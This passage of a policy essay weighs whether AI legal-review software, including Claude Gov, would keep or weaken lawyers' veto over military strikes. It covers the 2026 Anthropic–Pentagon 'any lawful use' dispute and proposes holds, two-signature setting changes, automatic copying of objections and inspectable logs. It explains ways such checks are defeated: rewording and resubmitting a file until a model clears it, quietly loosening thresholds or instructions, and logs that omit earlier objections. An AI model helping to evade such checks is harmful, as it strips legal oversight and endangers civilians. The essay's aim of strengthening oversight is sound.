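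Software can also delay a strike effectively, by withholding the target from the aircraft until someone releases the file. Or it can display a warning but still let the operator send the target. Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's model for national security users, has a safeguard that records a risk score for each request. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the safeguard can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. It isn't a legal check on strikes, but a legal check that worked the same way would record objections without stopping any strikes.

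In Jones's convoy case, the commander had to overrule a lawyer who was talking to him. He might find it easier to dismiss a warning on a screen. The software could require him to enter his name and a reason before overriding the warning, which is more than the convoy lawyer apparently got. But this would help only when the software raises an objection. If it clears the strike, or the approved rules don't cover the problem, nobody has to explain the decision.

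A lawyer's ability to take an objection outside the command is harder to reproduce in software. A program can copy an objection to a senior lawyer within a second, but it can only send messages to the addresses in its settings. Korsak, the Air Force lawyer who reported the Baghuz strike, eventually wrote to a Senate committee, and the Pentagon is unlikely to buy software that would send objections to Congress.

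No court can try a program, so liability has to rest on people. The commander remains responsible for an unlawful order however the legal review is done, but if approved software cleared the strike, he has a good argument that he made an honest mistake. A lawyer who approved a sensible-looking rule for the software would be hard to hold liable for a strike months later that she knew nothing about.

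Replacing an AI model may leave a better record than replacing a lawyer. According to the District Court, developers can't update a deployed Claude model piecemeal and have to train a new one instead. The Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new model before anyone uses it in operations. But a person can rewrite the model's instructions, or raise the limit from 0.1 to 0.15, without replacing the model, and an inspector who looked only for new versions would miss the change.

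### Why software might preserve the veto

Software could check strikes that no lawyer reviews today. At Kunduz, Colonel Klein might have stopped if a program had prompted him to explain how the informant could tell fighters from villagers. If he had gone ahead, investigators would have had a record of the question and his answer.

A program also isn't subject to the career and social pressures a lawyer can face when criticising the staff's plan. It can keep a full record, and it could apply the same limit in every headquarters, whereas the limits accepted by the five fictional lawyers who read the warehouse file ranged from 2 casualties to 60.

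The best reply is that the people who control the software can still be pressured through their careers. An official who wants fewer objections needs the cooperation of only the few people who can change the settings, instead of having to pressure hundreds of lawyers, some of whom would resist or disclose the pressure. The software also would not check every strike if a unit could bypass it by claiming self-defence, as Talon Anvil reportedly did with the ordinary rules.

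Using one standard everywhere also changes how errors are distributed. Suppose 100 proposed strikes share the same legal fault, and each goes to a different lawyer who has a 5 per cent chance of missing it. About 5 will get through. If software reviews them all and there is a 5 per cent chance that it has a blind spot for this fault, the average is still 5, but either none get through or all 100 do. However, a single correction to the software would remove the blind spot from every review, which training cannot do for lawyers.

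### Why it might remove the veto

The opposing argument is that an official who can tighten every software check with a single correction can loosen them all just as easily. When lawyers do the review, an order to be more permissive spreads slowly and unevenly, and some of them write memoranda against it.

An officer can also resubmit a strike until the software clears it. In the small test by Li and colleagues, the models wrongly cleared 11 of 70 unlawful plans even with an expert's checklist. If each run independently had that chance of error, an officer who submitted the same unlawful strike five times would get at least one clearance 57 per cent of the time. Without the checklist, the figure would be about 90 per cent. These figures are probably too high for exact repeats, since a model tends to repeat its answers, right or wrong. But the officer can reword the file between attempts,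 and he may do so because he sincerely believes the first draft understated the case for the strike.

A lawyer who hears the same question five times will ask what has changed, but software won't compare the versions unless someone has programmed it to. It also doesn't detect that its last objection went unanswered, and it can't refuse to work for the command again. Because software bears no liability, giving a warning carries no risk for it, and the warning may seem worth little.

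The best reply is that the human system has much the same faults, as the convoy and, if the reports are right, the boat strikes show. Engineers could also fix some of the software's faults quite easily by making the first objection stand until a person releases it and attaching every earlier version to the file.

That reply is convincing on repeated questions and unanswered objections. It is weaker on the single order, because a safeguard against sudden changes would often restrain the same officials who would have to install it. Engineering also can't settle liability, since only a law or regulation can establish who is responsible for a finding.

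### Unlawful orders and elected leaders

Some people think neither lawyers nor software should be able to block an elected government. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court against Anthropic, objects to a supplier having a "private veto over lawful operations." According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, wrote that operational control belongs to the President and the Pentagon, not to a technology company. The same argument applies to judge advocates, such as a Marine colonel in Miami, because they are unelected, while voters who dislike the President's wars can vote him or his party out.

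The usual answer is that the veto covers only unlawful orders. Elected senators consented to the Geneva Conventions, and an elected Congress protected the lawyers' independence by statute. A lawyer who stops a strike on shipwrecked survivors is therefore enforcing what elected officials decided, and the President has no authority to order such a strike.

This answer works for clear rules but less well for proportionality, because experts can't agree on where the limit is. A lawyer who blocks a strike at 12 expected casualties, when two colleagues out of five would clear it, may be imposing her own view of how to fight. In that case the commander has a better claim to decide, because he answers to elected leaders. So a veto should be stronger where the rule is clearer. A strike on a hospital that is still on the no-strike list could require a senior lawyer's approval, while a commander could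 overrule an objection to 12 expected casualties if he records why.

AFPI's phrase also presupposes that the operations are lawful. The government that orders a strike usually also decides whether it is lawful, and this was at the centre of the 2026 dispute over Claude.

### "Any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on another of its platforms and asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

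Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The second argument implies that some uses the company wanted to forbid might be legal. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who handled the talks, complained that the terms would restrict the department more than the law does. Both sides accepted that the Pentagon must obey the law, but they disagreed over whether a supplier could add its own limits.

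Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree, and it refused. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth accused it of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations and labelled it a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, which it said included the same two restrictions, according to OODA Loop's *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?*. If the deal did include them, the Pentagon may have cared less about the limits than about who would interpret them.

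Accounts differ on how much of a veto Anthropic had or wanted. Michael said its leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to telephone the company in real time for an exception to either restriction. Only the vendor could then have released the hold, possibly in the middle of an operation. This version is the most open to the democratic objection. A company has no public mandate, may not know the secret facts, and might not answer the call. But the District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage terms, and Amodei said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The restrictions were promises in a contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used the model, and couldn't alter it or shut it down once it was in place.

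The courts have so far split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, though she agreed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, applying a different and broader statute, upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's view that the Pentagon reasonably feared the company might redesign Claude to block functions the Pentagon considered authorised. The majority held that the company's motives didn't matter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the statute as aimed at sabotage, not at a contractor who openly enforces terms the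 government dislikes.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it.

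The two courts' reasoning can both be right about legal review software. As Lin found, the vendor can't access a model that is already checking strikes. But the vendor's training shapes how the next model will judge them, and the appeals court pointed out that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions for ever. Any supplier could train a model to object more or less often without anyone writing a new rule. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals.

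Excluding a company can also influence its competitors. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the Pentagon asked for a legal review model that flagged fewer legal problems, a supplier would now have to consider the possible consequences of refusing.

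The phrase "any lawful use" doesn't specify who decides what is lawful. In practice the executive branch decides, and its lawyers have declared the boat strikes legal in a secret memorandum. A supplier that disagreed would probably have no ground for complaint under such a contract. A company is a poor substitute for a judge advocate, but the phrase removes the company's limits without giving a judge advocate any power to object.

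### Designs that keep a human veto

One option is a hold that only a lawyer can release. When the software flags the noon strike, it locks the file, and the target can't go to an aircraft until a judge advocate unlocks it. The lawyer should also be able to lock files herself, so that she can stop a strike the software wrongly cleared. This would give American lawyers a formal veto that they have never had. The veto would also cover many lawful strikes, since about 60 of the 77 files flagged in the earlier example of 1,000 were false alarms. A milder version would let the next higher commander release the hold after hearing from his own lawyer. Commanders would still make the decision, but the one who wants the strike would not.

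Neither version works when the truck will be among houses in ten minutes, so the commander needs a way to release the hold himself in an emergency. Talon Anvil shows that emergency exceptions can be overused. The software could at least count how often each unit uses them. If a unit declares an emergency for 90 per cent of its holds and similar units do so for 10 per cent, someone should investigate the difference.

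A second safeguard is to require two authorities, for example the Judge Advocate General and the regional commander, to sign any change to the settings, including the model's instructions as well as the numerical limits. The main objection is delay, as the example of the tanks with tyres shows. A sensible compromise would let one person make the check stricter at once but require two to loosen it. Some changes will be hard to classify as stricter or looser, because an update that finds more tanks may also pick out more lorries. Two signatures also offer little protection if both people owe their posts to the same secretary.

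The software could also copy objections to senior lawyers outside the command. This would revive the legal technical channel for a brigade that has no lawyer. At the earlier rates, the software would produce roughly 23 to 39 objections a day if it reviewed 300 to 500 targets a day, the pace of the Iran campaign after three weeks. A senior office could read those, but mostly too late to stop an urgent strike. Copying only the objections that a commander overruled would give the office a shorter and more useful list. The software would have to send the copies automatically, because a commander could forget to send them.

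Finally, inspectors could have access to the logs. If the Pentagon has kept the target file, the model and its instructions, an investigator could rerun the review, which he can't do with a conversation between a commander and a lawyer. He should rerun it several times because the answer can vary. The log must include every attempt, or it could show one clearance and omit the four objections before it. Someone also has to read the log. According to the Brennan Center, the Pentagon has halved the staff of the office that oversees much of its operational testing and closed most of its civilian protection work. Korsak preserved the evidence from Baghuz, but the inspector general's report still stalled.

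Of the four measures, only the hold can stop a strike. The other three make it harder to weaken the hold unnoticed, so a headquarters that adopted only the hold might not keep it for long.

### Article 82 and Congress

A headquarters could plausibly comply with Article 82 under any of the three divisions of labour. Even a lawyer who only approved the rules months earlier counts as available if the commander can telephone her. Complying with software alone would be harder, because the drafters in 1977 surely meant people.

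Article 36 of the same protocol, which requires states to review new weapons before using them, may matter more. Goussac and Liivoja argue in their Lieber Institute essay that if such a review finds the normal use of an AI system unlawful, that finding should overrule any advice in favour of using it. They also want states to look at what a system does rather than argue over whether it counts as a weapon. On that approach, software that clears strikes would need a legal review, and probably another after a significant change. The lawyers who review it would have more authority than the lawyer in the targeting cell, but over the software in general, not over a particular strike. The United States isn't bound by the protocol, but it has long done legal reviews of its weapons.

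American policy leaves plenty of room to automate strike decisions. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior leaders to check that a weapon allows "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to the Brennan Center, people can meet this requirement through broader decisions about where and how to use the weapon, which is close to approving the rules in advance. A 2024 White House memorandum set safeguards for AI in national security, but agencies can waive any that get in the way of critical operations.

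In March 2026 the Brennan Center judged that Congress had done very little. By July senators were moving to restrict how the Pentagon develops and uses AI, but *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) found that important gaps remained in protecting civilians. The Brennan Center wants Congress to require testing before and during use and to restore the testing office's staff. Both measures would help find bad software, but they would not settle who can release a hold or change a limit.

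Congress could deal with that in a few sentences of law. It could extend the 2004 ban on interference to the settings of any software that produces legal findings. It could also require an explanation whenever someone loosens a legal check, as it already does when the Defense Secretary removes a Judge Advocate General. The committees can receive such reports in secret if the administration objects, as it probably would, that they reveal military limits to the enemy.

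Members of Congress can also ask for information without passing a law. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) urges them to question Pentagon officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. On the veto, they could usefully ask how many objections the software produced, how many a person overruled and how quickly, and how often staff reran a file after an objection. If a command reported that people had overruled all 77 objections, each within a minute, members would have good reason to doubt that anyone was reading them, even if 60 were false alarms.
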